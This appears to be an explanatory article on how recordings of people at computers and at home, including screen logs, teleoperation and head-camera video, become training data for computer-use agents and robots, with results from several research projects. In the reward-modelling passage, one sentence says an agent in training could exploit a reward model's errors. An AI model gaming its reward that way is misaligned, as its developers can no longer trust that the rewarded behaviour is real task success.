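# Recording human activity to train computer-use agents and robots

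## Why are developers recording people at work and at home?

Companies and university laboratories record people using computers and working with their hands, and train AI systems on the recordings. Some are computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software by reading the screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes. Others are embodied agents, which act through a physical body such as a robot arm, a humanoid or a car. Both need step-by-step examples of people doing things, and the internet has few in a usable form. Developers therefore commission recordings, pay people to wear cameras at home, log their own employees' screens and look for old records to convert into training data.

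### Renaming a file, folding a shirt

Renaming a file takes a few seconds. A person clicks the file, presses F2, types a new name and presses Enter. A record of this, used to teach an agent the same task, is a demonstration. To train on it, a developer first turns it into a trajectory: the task written out as an ordered list of observations and the actions taken on them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCUA*, an open project for building computer-use agents, define a trajectory as an instruction followed by states and actions in turn. In symbols:

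$$I:\quad s_0 \to a_0 \to s_1 \to a_1 \to \cdots \to s_T \to a_T$$

$I$ is the instruction in words, each $s$ is the state of the computer, which the agent receives as a screenshot, and each $a$ is one action from a short list: click at a given point, drag, scroll, type text, press a key, wait, or stop. In the file example, $s_0$ is the folder window and $a_0$ is a click at the file's coordinates. $s_1$ is the same window with the file highlighted, and $a_1$ is pressing the F2 key. The sequence continues until a final action ends the task and marks it as a success or a failure.

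For a robot folding a shirt, the observations are camera images and the positions of its joints, and the actions are movement commands to its motors. One way to record both is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely while a computer logs every movement. If the person instead folds the shirt by hand in front of a camera, the video contains no motor commands, and someone has to work out later what a robot should do to get the same result.

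What comes out of training is a policy, the learned rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does next. The simplest way to get one is behaviour cloning: training the policy to predict the action a human took in each recorded situation. Two textbooks, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), both treat it as ordinary supervised learning, the method that also trains a model to label photographs. With $N$ recorded pairs, the developer looks for the settings $\theta$ of the policy $\pi_\theta$ that make the average error smallest:

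$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(\pi_\theta(s_i),\, a_i\big)$$

The loss $L$ measures how far the policy's action is from the person's. If the policy proposes Delete where the person pressed F2, the loss is high, and training shifts the policy's settings towards F2. Every recorded action counts as correct. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* states the underlying assumption that the expert acts optimally, but real people make mistakes, such as opening the wrong menu first.

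### What the web leaves out

Language models learned from text that people had already put online. In 2022, while training a model to play the video game Minecraft, OpenAI explained why agents can't do the same. In text, the "action" to predict is just the next word, which is already on the page. A video of somebody making a presentation shows what happened on the screen, but not the keys and mouse movements that made it happen. A finished spreadsheet shows even less, because it doesn't include the order of the steps. The web has plenty of well-named files and instructions for renaming files, but it very rarely pairs a particular screen with the click that a person made on it.

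For robots the shortage is more severe. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a human would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a modern vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported by then, which combined video and motor positions, came to about one year. Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist, co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose parcel-sorting machines gather data as they work, and he proposes closing the gap with more machines of that sort. The comparison assumes that a robot needs as much data as a chatbot, and nobody knows whether that is true. Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told the technology publication Rest of World that the idea of scaling up robot data this way is "very unproven".

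Developers can partly work around the missing actions by inferring them from video. For OpenAI's Minecraft project, described in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) paid contractors to play while software logged their keyboard and mouse input. They used these logs to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers what action was taken between two video frames. This is easier than predicting a player's next action because the model uses the frames after the action as well as those before it. The team then used the model to label 70,000 hours of ordinary online video with actions, and trained another model to imitate the labelled behaviour. *Watch and Learn* (2025) applied the same approach to software tutorials.

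Developers can use online video if someone has first assembled recordings that include the actions taken. This works best when actions are clear-cut, as on a computer, where a key is either down or up. Hand movements are harder to recover, and Goldberg thinks that extracting precise finger and object motion from two-dimensional video will remain out of reach for the foreseeable future. An error of less than a millimetre can be enough to drop a glass of water.

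### Four sources of recordings

The most controlled recordings are commissioned demonstrations. For *OpenCUA*, Wang and colleagues had people install a tool on their own computers that captured screen video, mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree, a machine-readable list of the buttons and text fields on the screen. Collecting about 22,000 tasks, at around ten an hour, took six months and cost roughly $20,000, or less than a dollar a task before the cost of processing. For *CUA-Suite*, Nayak, Lin and colleagues (2026) made denser recordings, with continuous video at 30 frames a second and every click, drag, scroll and keystroke logged to the millisecond. They asked experts to design tasks they would do at work, from renaming a folder to running a simulation. The roughly 10,000 tasks fill about 55 hours, an average of 20 seconds each, so many of them must be closer to renaming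 a folder than to running a simulation.

Contributors to such a project have considerable control over what they share. Those who recorded for Wang and colleagues signed a consent form and could inspect everything before uploading it, and reviewers rejected any task that contained private information. The data loses some realism because people who dislike the terms stay away, a skew the researchers acknowledge. Such projects can still be expensive. *ScaleCUA* (2025), another open dataset project, calls collecting trajectories particularly costly because software keeps changing and many tasks need their own files.

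Teleoperation produces data specifically for robots, but it is expensive because every hour of recording requires a robot as well as a person. At a site planned for Fujian, according to China Daily (2026), operators in virtual-reality gear will guide robots through stacking cups and wiping tables while sensors log each joint movement and pressure point. Sixth Tone's *Inside China's Robot Training Factory* describes a similar operation in Shanghai that covers 4,000 square metres. The data includes the details a robot needs, such as motor positions, but Rest of World reports that teleoperation fails to prepare robots for the variety of real settings.

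Employers can record employees doing their normal work to train AI, so nobody has to stage the tasks. Meta records mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots because "our models need real examples of how people actually use them", a spokesperson told Roytburg (2026) in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*. For physical work, employees wear cameras, as in the Indian factories that DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) covers. The employer already pays for the hours, so the extra cost is mostly equipment and software, plus the cost of any slowdown in work. A data supplier in Dongguan told Rest of World that some Chinese factory owners have held back because they fear slowing people down. The recordings are as realistic as possible because they include interruptions and half-finished jobs. But the employer chooses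 which applications and hours to record, and employees who object have to raise it with their boss.

Crowdsourced and wearable video is usually egocentric, meaning it is filmed from the wearer's viewpoint with a head-mounted camera or smart glasses. It shows hands, objects and rooms, and some set-ups add wrist sensors. It is cheaper than teleoperation because no robot is involved. An analyst quoted in Yang's *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* puts the cost at a recording device plus $5 to $20 an hour, depending on the region. One supplier in the same article finds only about half the footage usable, which roughly doubles the cost of each usable hour.

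Micro1, a Californian data company, told Yang that about 4,000 people in 71 countries send it more than 160,000 hours of footage a month. That is about 18 years of footage every month, compared with Goldberg's one year of robot data, although the footage does not include motor commands. Micro1's vice president for robotics data thinks robots need "probably billions of hours". His company sells this data, so he has an interest in a high estimate, but even one billion hours would take Micro1 about 520 years to collect at its present rate.

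Contributors of this kind choose when to switch the camera on and, within a list of chores, what to film. They film in real homes, but their behaviour is a little less realistic. Gao Bo, who films herself doing housework in Shandong for six hours a day, told Rest of World that the daily cleaning has left her flat spotless. Her footage would therefore give a robot many examples of wiping but few of dirty surfaces.

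The remaining source is records that already exist, such as online tutorials and the documents, spreadsheets and messages that pile up in any office. Roytburg mentions a report that OpenAI, through the data firm Handshake AI, asked contractors to upload real work from previous jobs after removing confidential material. Such records are cheap to gather because the work is already done, and they are authentic because nobody made them for a machine. But like web data, they often leave out the steps that produced the work. A slide deck shows only the result. A message thread is more useful because it preserves who asked for what and in which order, but it doesn't record the clicks. The people in these records usually have the least control over how they are used, since they wrote for colleagues, perhaps years ago, and may have left the company since.

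### From motion study to training data

People have filmed work to capture the skill in it for more than a century. Frank Gilbreth started as a trainee on a building site in 1885 and noticed that each bricklayer used three sets of motions: one for teaching, one for working slowly and one for working fast. He and Lillian Gilbreth later filmed workers beside a special clock and attached a small electric light to the worker's hand so that a photograph would trace its path. Gilbreth and Gilbreth (1915), in *Motion Models*, turned these traces into wire models for teaching learners, and Gilbreth and Gilbreth (1918), in *Applied Motion Study*, boasted of traditional knowledge "collected, measured, sorted, tagged and labelled". In offices, typewriters had mechanical keystroke counters before 1913, according to *Electronic monitoring in the workplace*. *The Electronic Supervisor* (1987), an Office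 of Technology Assessment study for Congress, estimated that employers used computer statistics such as keystrokes and time per transaction to help evaluate around 6 million American office workers. Today's software can also track screens, locations and the pitch of a voice on the phone. It is unclear whether monitoring improves performance. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* cites a 2022 analysis, pooling studies of more than 23,000 people, that found no link between the two.

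That finding matters less when a recording is used to train a machine, because it can be useful without making anyone work harder. A supervisor who wants to rank typists needs a number and can throw away what they typed, but training a policy requires the screen as it stood before each keystroke. A training log therefore tends to hold far more than a productivity score does about the person and about whoever was writing to them. And if people demonstrate a job differently from the way they do it, as Gilbreth's bricklayers did, a developer who wants the real method has a reason to record them when they aren't demonstrating.

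Machines have learned from recorded workers before, in a narrow sense. According to Noble's *Social Choice in Machine Design*, General Electric developed a method called record-playback in 1946 and 1947, in which a machine tool recorded a machinist's movements and reproduced them. This captured tacit knowledge, the skill that people use but have not written down, without anyone having to put it into words. The industry instead adopted numerical control, which turns a mathematical description of the part into cutting commands. Noble argues in *Forces of Production* that rival methods lost out because they left control of production with skilled workers, and EBSCO's account suggests that record-playback may have disappointed managers by making the machinist more valuable. Record-playback could only repeat the recorded movements, whereas behaviour cloning aims to generalise from many people's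 recordings to files and shirts that none of them touched. The developer also doesn't need any particular one of those people back for the next job.

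## How does a screen recording train a computer-use agent?

Commercial developers rarely publish how they turn recordings into agents, but Wang and colleagues released the whole process behind OpenCUA, including the recording tool, processing methods, trained models and AgentNet, a dataset of about 22,000 tasks. The process has five steps: record a session, compress the log, match each action to a picture of the screen, add written reasoning, and fine-tune an existing model on the result.

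### From raw log to training example

The recording tool runs in the background while the contributor works. Besides the video and input events, it saves the accessibility tree, which helps a reviewer check what each click landed on. The 634 contributors were students, crowdworkers and staff of annotation companies, and they picked their own tasks from a list of about 200 applications and websites. Wang and colleagues accepted some mistakes, unlike earlier projects that had asked for flawless demonstrations, because an agent also needs examples of people recovering from mistakes.

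A typical task produces thousands of log entries, partly because every mouse movement adds more. Fixed rules reduce these to a short list of actions. They keep only the start and end of each mouse movement, add up consecutive scrolls, join keystrokes into text, and treat Ctrl+C as one action.

Suppose a contributor renames the file scan003 to invoice-march. The task is too short for AgentNet, which asked for more than 15 steps, but the rules work the same way. With invented but realistic numbers, 80 log entries become four actions, and the software adds a fifth to mark the end:

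| Raw log entries | Action | Screenshot paired with it |
|---|---|---|
| 48 mouse movements, button down, button up | click at (412, 306) | The folder, before the mouse started to move |
| F2 down, F2 up | press F2 | The folder with scan003 highlighted |
| 26 key events for 13 characters | type "invoice-march" | The name field, open for editing |
| Enter down, Enter up | press Enter | The new name, typed but not confirmed |
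| None | stop, success | The folder with the renamed file |

The screenshot for the click comes from before the mouse moved. When the click happens, the pointer is already on the file, so a model trained on that frame could learn to click wherever the pointer is. That model would do well on recordings but fail on a live computer, where nobody has put the pointer in place. The software therefore goes back to the start of the mouse movement and searches backwards for the last frame that looks different.

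Wang and colleagues trained an agent on 27,000 trajectories made up only of pairs like these. It completed only 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test with 369 tasks on a real Ubuntu desktop where a script checks the result. A pair records that somebody pressed F2 when a certain screen was showing, but not why they pressed it.

The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, write the reasons for each action afterwards. For each step, the model compares the screenshots before and after the action and checks whether the action was correct and necessary. It then writes a long, detailed monologue covering the goal, what has happened so far and what to do next. To help the model see what the person clicked, the software puts a red marker on the spot and supplies an enlarged view of the area. Training skips the steps the model marks as wrong, but the reasoning for later steps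 can refer to the mistake and explain the correction. Writing the reasons costs about 60 cents a task and brought the total bill for the dataset to around $32,000.

Nobody asked the contributors what they were thinking, so a language model writes a plausible account of why a person might have made the recorded clicks, and the agent learns from both. An agent trained on 27,000 trajectories scored 18.5% with this reasoning and a better mix of training data, compared with 4.4% without them. Not all of that gain came from the reasoning, but in a narrower test that changed only the reasoning's style, adding reflection on errors raised the score from 11.5% to 15.3%.

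The last step is fine-tuning, which adjusts a model that can already read text and images. For the F2 step, the input is the instruction, the two screenshots so far and a line of history recording the click on scan003. The output to learn is the monologue (in essence, the file is highlighted, so its name needs to be open for editing), followed by the command to press F2. If $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ are the pieces of that output, $I$ is the instruction, $h$ is the written history and $S$ is the set of recent screenshots, normally three, then training minimises

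$$-\sum_j \log p_\theta\big(y_j \mid y_1,\dots,y_{j-1},\, I,\, h,\, S\big)$$

This is still behaviour cloning, but the model learns to reproduce the added reasoning as well as the recorded action. Only 20% of the training for the 7-billion-parameter OpenCUA model used trajectories. Another 20% covered locating things on screens, and the remaining 60% used general text and images.

The largest OpenCUA model, with 72 billion parameters, completed 45% of tasks on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the test, in October 2025, compared with 5% for the model it started from. The team supplemented the human recordings with 8,000 trajectories produced by agents using OpenAI's o3 model. Skills also carried over between operating systems. An agent trained on 7,000 Ubuntu recordings completed 9.8% of the Ubuntu tasks, and 18.5% after the team added 3,000 more recordings from Ubuntu and 17,000 from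 Windows and macOS. But the agents were fragile, and differences as small as the system date could change whether one of the smaller models finished a task.

### Filling in the missing log

Online tutorials come without a log, and the inverse dynamics model that Baker and colleagues built for Minecraft was a way to fill it in. With $o_t$ for the video frame at time $t$, $a_t$ for the action and $T$ for the last frame, the two models in their method estimate

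$$\text{inverse dynamics model: } p(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_T) \qquad \text{policy: } \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t)$$

The only difference is whether the list of frames continues past the action. Once "invoice" has appeared in a name field, a model can easily infer that somebody typed it, but a policy has to infer from the earlier frames alone that the person wants to rename the file.

Baker and colleagues trained their inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours of contractors' play. On play outside its training data, the model predicted 90.6% of key presses correctly and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movement. Later tests suggested that 100 hours would have been enough, and the team estimated that the labelled data they needed would have cost about $2,000. Paying contractors to play for 70,000 hours, the amount of online video the team used, would have cost millions.

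The policy trained on this video could chop down trees, swim and hunt, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables an hour, while the contractors made 5.44. After further training on a small set of recordings in which contractors built a house in ten minutes, it also began to make wooden and stone tools.

In *VideoAgentTrek*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied the method to ordinary software. They searched YouTube for phrases such as "Excel tutorial" and added a whole channel when at least 80% of a sample of its videos was suitable. This produced 55,000 videos, or about 10,000 hours. They then used a program that detects mouse pointers to remove talking heads and slides, which left 7,377 hours.

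Their inverse dynamics model has two parts. The first finds when an action happened and what kind it was, and the second works out details such as the coordinates of a click or the text typed. The team trained both on OpenCUA's raw logs, using 154 hours of them for the first part. GPT-5 then wrote the reasoning for each action, using what the presenter said within a minute before or after it. Tutorials have an advantage over AgentNet here because presenters often explain aloud what a click is for. The team extracted 1.52 million steps from 39,000 videos, compared with roughly 420,000 steps in AgentNet.

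The labels are much worse than in Minecraft. The detector found about 70% of the actions in a video, and human reviewers accepted 66% of the 500 detailed labels they checked. If those errors are independent, fewer than half of the actions in a tutorial end up with a correct label. The detector did worst on single key presses, finding only 8% of them, because they leave so little trace on the screen. In a video of somebody renaming scan003, it would probably miss the F2 key press. An agent trained on these labels would click the file and start typing, which in a Windows folder jumps to a different file.

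Even so, the video helped. A 7-billion-parameter model initially completed 4.5% of OSWorld tasks. After fine-tuning on human demonstrations alone, it completed 9.3% of OSWorld-Verified tasks. Training it on the video before the same demonstrations raised this to 14.1%, or 15.8% when Lu and colleagues allowed 50 steps instead of 20. With half of the video, it reached 13.3%. On AgentNetBench, which checks single steps from 100 held-out tasks against several acceptable answers, accuracy rose from 64.1% to 69.3%.

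These tests used the mined videos in addition to human demonstrations. OpenCUA's 7-billion-parameter model, which starts from the same base model, reached about 28% within 50 steps without the videos. The comparison is rough because OpenCUA's model also had about six times as much training, but it gives no reason to think that tutorials have made clean recordings unnecessary.

Other developers can now label recordings this way without building everything themselves. p(doom)'s *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts*, available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, infers clicks, key presses, scrolling and pointer movements from ten screenshots covering about two seconds.

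### Eleven million hours

Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes a far larger attempt. The San Francisco company trained an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of contractors' recordings and used it to label 11 million hours of screen video. The company trained its agent, FDM-1, on an unspecified portion of that video.

Unlike OpenCUA, FDM-1 takes in video at 30 frames a second and produces no written reasoning before it acts. Its actions are individual key presses, key releases, scrolls and small mouse movements, whereas OpenCUA can click on a given point in a single action. To limit the number of possible mouse movements, the software splits each one into a horizontal and a vertical part and assigns each part to one of 49 bins, which are narrow for small movements and wide for large ones. A compression model fits nearly two hours of video into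 a million tokens, the units of data such models process. Standard Intelligence says this is 50 times as efficient as the previous best.

The company tested the automatic labels by comparing training on them with training on the contractors' own logs. The automatic labels led to better mouse control, presumably because there were far more of them. Typing and verbal tasks improved more slowly than with contractor data, which the company attributes to errors in the labels. *VideoAgentTrek* also had trouble with the keyboard, so the weakness seems to lie in the method rather than in one team's model. In another test, FDM-1 used arrow keys to steer a real car around a block in San Francisco after training on less than an hour of driving data.

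These are all the company's own tests. It reports no score on OSWorld or any other public benchmark, so there is no way to tell whether 11 million hours of video produced a better office assistant than AgentNet's 22,000 tasks did.

### Are screenshots enough?

Standard Intelligence thinks that agents trained on screenshots can't learn continuous tasks such as shaping a part in design software, and Nayak and colleagues make the same argument for *CUA-Suite*. Screenshots record where a person clicked. Video also records how the pointer slowed down near its target, how the person corrected a drag halfway, and what the program displayed in between. Developers can extract screenshots from video later, but can't do the reverse.

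That last point is hard to dispute, and it is a good reason to keep the video if storage is cheap, but it doesn't show whether agents learn more from video. Nayak and colleagues tested OpenCUA's 32-billion-parameter model on 256 of their tasks, in 87 professional programs, and it placed 37.7% of its clicks and drags within 50 pixels of the person's. Human reviewers judged 576 steps and found that the model chose the right kind of action 86% of the time, but the right spot in only 52% of the steps that needed one. In the drawing program Krita, for example, it picked a panel on the far right when the tool it needed was on the left.

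These are failures to find something in a still picture, so more labelled screenshots of Krita might fix them just as well as video of somebody using it would. The results show that agents struggle with professional software, but not that the missing frames are the cause. Nayak and colleagues leave the direct comparison, training one agent on video and another on screenshots of the same tasks, to future work.

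### Learning from ordinary phone use

People made most of the recordings above to demonstrate something. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) instead uses recordings of everyday phone use. They come from Screenomics, a research project that captures phone screens continuously and has an archive of about 170 million screenshots from 257 adults. The paper uses four weeks of recordings from 20 of them in spring 2021, a total of 1.9 million screenshots and about 1,800 hours of use.

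A tool called NAPsack turned these into 359,219 described actions. It uses a vision-language model that takes up to 60 frames at a time and describes what the person did in each stretch, which lasts about 15 seconds on average. The archive contains no record of taps or typing, which makes the descriptions less accurate. On desktop sessions that the researchers had labelled by hand, the tool's descriptions scored 0.60 out of 1 for similarity using pictures alone, and 0.70 using mouse and keyboard events as well.

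The researchers then trained LongNAP, a model that receives a person's last 16 actions and predicts the next eight. It writes down what the person seems to be doing, searches its earlier notes about them for anything relevant, and then makes its prediction. Another language model later scores how closely the prediction matches what the person did, and training favours the reasoning that led to higher scores.

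LongNAP averaged 0.38 when a separate model was trained on two weeks of each person's data and tested on the fourth week. Plain imitation of the recorded actions scored 0.21, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.27 when given relevant examples from the person's past. About 17% of LongNAP's predictions were mostly right, as were 26% of its highest-confidence predictions. The same language model scored predictions in training and testing, so LongNAP may have learned to produce what that model scores highly. But two of the researchers also compared predictions by hand, and they preferred LongNAP's 79% of the time.

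LongNAP's lead over Gemini shrank from 39% to 13% on people whose data it had not trained on. Much of the value therefore seems to come from recording the particular person rather than from collecting general examples of how to use a spreadsheet. LongNAP also can't operate a phone. It predicts in words that someone will open a messaging app, but another agent would have to find the icon.

### How much do human recordings add?

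The two main alternatives to recording people are having existing agents produce synthetic trajectories and using reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries tasks and training makes the actions that earned a reward more likely.

In *GUI-360°*, Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a largely automatic pipeline for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. They gathered people's questions from search engines, forums and help pages, and a language model turned each one into a concrete task. For example, "How to make text bold" might become an instruction to make "Hello World" bold in a particular document. A set of 66 template files covered about 95% of the questions. After a filter removed a quarter of the tasks as unworkable, an agent, rather than a person, carried out the rest and logged its own actions. The published dataset has more than 1.2 million steps, nearly three times as many as AgentNet,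 and includes failures. Training on it improved models considerably, but they remained less reliable than people.

The fairest comparison of human and automated data covers a narrower skill, finding the right item on a screen. In *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations*, Feizi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) took 56,000 screenshots from recorded tasks and had annotators label nearly every visible element, 3.56 million in all. They then trained copies of the same small model, each on 100,000 examples from either this dataset, GroundCUA, or one of four others that relied on automated or synthetic methods. The copy trained on GroundCUA had clearly the best average score across four tests.

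The human demonstrations may not explain GroundCUA's better results, since they mainly determined which screens the annotators saw. GroundCUA has 64 labelled elements per screenshot, while JEDI, a rival dataset, has seven. An automated method that labelled small icons as thoroughly might do as well.

On complete tasks the advantage is harder to find. Feizi and colleagues paired their model with OpenAI's o3, which decided what to do while the smaller model found the place to click. They list these scores on OSWorld-Verified, all from 2025:

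| Agent | Data behind its screen skills | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | General training | 5.0% |
| o3 alone | Undisclosed | 23.0% |
| OpenCUA-72B (best run) | Mostly human demonstrations, some agent-made | 46.1% |
| o3 with GroundNext-3B | Human-labelled screens | 50.6% |
| o3 with JEDI-7B | Largely synthetic screens | 51.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Undisclosed | 62.9% |

The synthetic data matched the human-labelled data's score, but it required a model more than twice the size and about 9 million examples instead of 700,000. Anthropic doesn't disclose its training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of Claude's lead came from recordings. The table is useful for comparing kinds of data, but it is too old to rank the agents on sale in December 2026. On UI-Vision, a test of finding items on desktop screens, Nayak and colleagues report that the best score rose from 25.5%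 to 47.7% in about a year.

The Minecraft project is still the clearest evidence that imitating recordings helps reinforcement learning. Collecting one log takes 60 attack commands in a row, so an agent that chose at random between attacking and not attacking would succeed about once in a billion billion attempts and almost never earn a reward to learn from. Baker and colleagues found that an agent starting from nothing never learned to collect logs reliably. An agent that had first imitated human video could earn rewards, and reinforcement learning then improved it until it made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games, a task that usually takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes. It also made iron pickaxes in over 80% of games, compared with 57% for human players who had the same goal.

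A modern computer-use agent is built on a model whose training text included many instructions for renaming files, and that model can finish a few OSWorld tasks even without special training. Starting from recordings therefore probably helps a modern agent less than it helped the Minecraft agent. None of these published experiments compares human recordings, synthetic trajectories and reinforcement learning on whole tasks, using the same capable model and an equal budget for each.

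Recordings can also support reinforcement learning by helping to decide when an agent is rewarded. In *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AgentNet's human demonstrations, along with agents' own attempts at other tasks, to train a model that judges whether a sequence of screens fulfils an instruction. Nearly all the human demonstrations were successes, so the team created failures by having GPT-5.2 write instructions that suited the same screens but didn't match what the person had done. The trained model was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 75.0% for GPT-5.2. An agent in training could learn to exploit the remaining errors. But an agent rewarded this way can rename a file by any method that ends with the right name on the screen, even if the contributor did it by pressing F2.

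## How does video of human hands train a robot?

A head-mounted camera filming somebody folding a shirt saves only the picture, whereas a screen recorder saves every key press. Software has to estimate from the video how the hands moved and convert that into movements the robot's hands can make. Goldberg doubts that precise finger motion can be recovered this way, but developers have mostly gone ahead with imprecise estimates. They train on many of these, then use a little robot data to connect them to the movements of real motors.

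### From hands to joint angles

*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process. Most of the team works at NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also develops AI models for robots. They used colour video from head-mounted cameras to train a two-armed robot whose hands can each move in 22 independent ways.

The software has to locate the camera as well as the hands. When the wearer turns to look at the door, the shirt and both hands slide across the picture even if the hands stay still. One program works out from the changing scene how the camera moved. Another estimates the hand pose: the position and orientation, in three dimensions, of 21 points on each hand, measured from the camera. For the wrist, the two estimates combine like this:

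$$W_t = T_t\,H_t, \qquad \Delta W_t = W_0^{-1}\,W_t$$

$T_t$ is the camera's position and orientation in the room at time $t$, and $H_t$ is the wrist's position and orientation relative to the camera. Multiplying them gives $W_t$, the wrist's position and orientation in the room. $\Delta W_t$ is how far the wrist has moved and turned since the start of a short stretch of action. If the wearer lifts a sleeve ten centimetres while glancing at the door, $\Delta W_t$ is still a ten-centimetre lift, and a robot arm can make the same movement from wherever its wrist is.

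Finger motion is harder to transfer because a robot's fingers differ from a person's in length and range. In a step called retargeting, software searches for joint angles that bring the robot hand close to the person's hand shape without bending any joint past its limit. Zheng and colleagues tested whether retargeting helped. Policies that learned only wrist motion from the video did poorly on every task, often gripping tools too weakly or closing the hand too soon. Learning fingertip positions and converting them to joint angles later worked better on some tasks, but small errors produced implausible hand shapes.

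Many robots have a simple two-fingered gripper instead of a hand. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, most of whom work at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, used points on the palm, middle finger and ring finger to stand in for the gripper's position. They didn't try to estimate how far the gripper should open, because it is hard to tell from video how open a hand is when it is holding something. The robot had to learn that from robot data.

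The quality of the hand tracking depends on the camera. For *EgoDex*, Hoque, Huang and colleagues (2025) filmed 829 hours of tabletop tasks, from tying shoelaces to folding laundry, with Apple's Vision Pro headset, which tracks every joint of each hand during filming. Zheng and colleagues mixed this footage into about 20,000 hours of rougher video. Build AI's *Egocentric-100K*, by contrast, contains 100,405 hours of factory work in silent, single-camera video only 456 pixels wide. The files list the factory, the worker and the length of each clip, but no hand positions, so anyone who wants to train a robot on them has to estimate the hand poses first. According to the data-labelling company Labellerr, in *10 Egocentric Datasets Reshaping Robotics and AI in 2026* (2026), Build AI released 10,000 hours in November 2025, this larger set a month later and about a million hours in April 2026.

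### Three stages of training

Zheng and colleagues used the estimated movements to train a vision-language-action model, a policy that takes in camera images and an instruction in words and produces movements for a robot. Developers build these policies on models that have already learned from images and text, so the policy can usually tell a shirt from a towel before it has any robot data. In symbols, it is

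$$\pi_\theta(a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H} \mid o_t,\, l)$$

where $o_t$ is what the cameras show, $l$ is an instruction such as "fold the T-shirt", and the $a$'s are a short run of upcoming movements. Training is again behaviour cloning, but for most of it the "correct" actions are the software's estimates of what a person's hands did.

The first stage is pretraining on 20,854 hours of human video from 9,869 scenes, including homes, flower shops and electronics repair shops. Human video lacks the joint positions that a robot records, so the model receives a placeholder instead.

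The second stage, called mid-training, uses recordings of people and a robot doing the same kinds of task at matching tables. Each of the 344 tasks has about 30 human demonstrations and five teleoperated robot demonstrations, for a total of roughly 50 hours of human data and four hours of robot data. The people wore motion-capture gloves and used the same camera arrangement as the robot, so their recordings match the robot's far more closely than video from a workplace such as a flower shop would.

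In the last stage, the developer fine-tunes the model on teleoperated demonstrations of the specific task. Most tasks had 100 demonstrations, but rolling up a T-shirt had 20 because it needs less precise control.

Newer systems often use a world action model, which predicts the next video frames as well as the next movements. If a robot lets go of a sleeve, the model has to predict both the opening hand and the falling cloth. This makes human video more useful, because the next frames show what happened to the cloth even when the estimate of the hand's movement is poor.

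### Does the skill carry over?

Zheng and colleagues tested their robot on five tasks: rolling a T-shirt and putting it in a basket, sorting cards from a tight deck, moving fruit with tongs, unscrewing a bottle cap, and transferring liquid with a syringe. Without the second stage, the average score rose from 0.30 after 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 after 20,000. The score gives partial credit. In the shirt task, for example, a first fold earns 0.3 even if the robot then stops, so 0.71 doesn't mean the robot finished 71% of its attempts.

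The second stage mattered most when robot data was scarce. With one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, the full model folded a shirt in 88% of attempts. With the same number of demonstrations for each of three water bottles, it unscrewed them in 55% of attempts. Models that had skipped either of the first two stages failed. Neither task was in the mid-training data, but that data did include other kinds of folding, so folding wasn't entirely new to the robot.

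Kareer and colleagues used human video for a narrower purpose, to teach an existing vision-language-action model tasks that its robot data didn't cover. They filmed 14 hours of people doing these tasks, then fine-tuned the model, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, on an even mix of this video and robot recordings of the most similar tasks.

| Task | What only the human video showed | Robot data alone | With human video |
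|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | An unfamiliar kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | An unfamiliar home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs | The rule of sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows give the success rate, and the others measure how many objects or eggs ended up in the right place. On the spice rack and dresser, human video helped both the part of the model that chooses the next step and the part that moves the arms. The researchers tested the two parts separately, and using human video for either one alone worked less well than using it for both. The egg result is weaker evidence of this, because the robot could already pick up eggs and may have learned only a rule. When only the step-choosing part had learned from human video, the robot sometimes received the instruction to put a necklace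 in the jewellery box but put it in the organiser.

The human video helped only models that had already trained on plenty of robot data. Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with models that had trained on smaller shares of the company's robot tasks. Models with none of that training, or a quarter of it, gained nothing from the human video. On the dresser task, even half wasn't enough, and the video may have made the robot slightly worse.

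That seems to conflict with *EgoScale*, in which the model trained on human video before any robot data and still benefited. The most likely explanation is the amount of video. Fourteen hours can teach a new kitchen or sorting rule to a model that already relates human hands to grippers, but learning that relationship from human video probably takes thousands of hours. *GR00T N1.5*, an earlier NVIDIA model, fits the same pattern. It succeeded with unfamiliar objects 15% of the time without extra training, and 55% of the time after further training that included human videos of those objects.

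A more direct test is to train one model on human video and another on the same number of hours of robot data. Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) did this in *HumanScale* with 5,000 hours of each, then fine-tuned both models on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations of 15 tasks. On a real robot, the model that started with human video had a success rate 52.5% higher than the other model's in familiar conditions and 90% higher in unfamiliar ones. These are relative gains, so 90% higher could mean a success rate of 38% instead of 20%.

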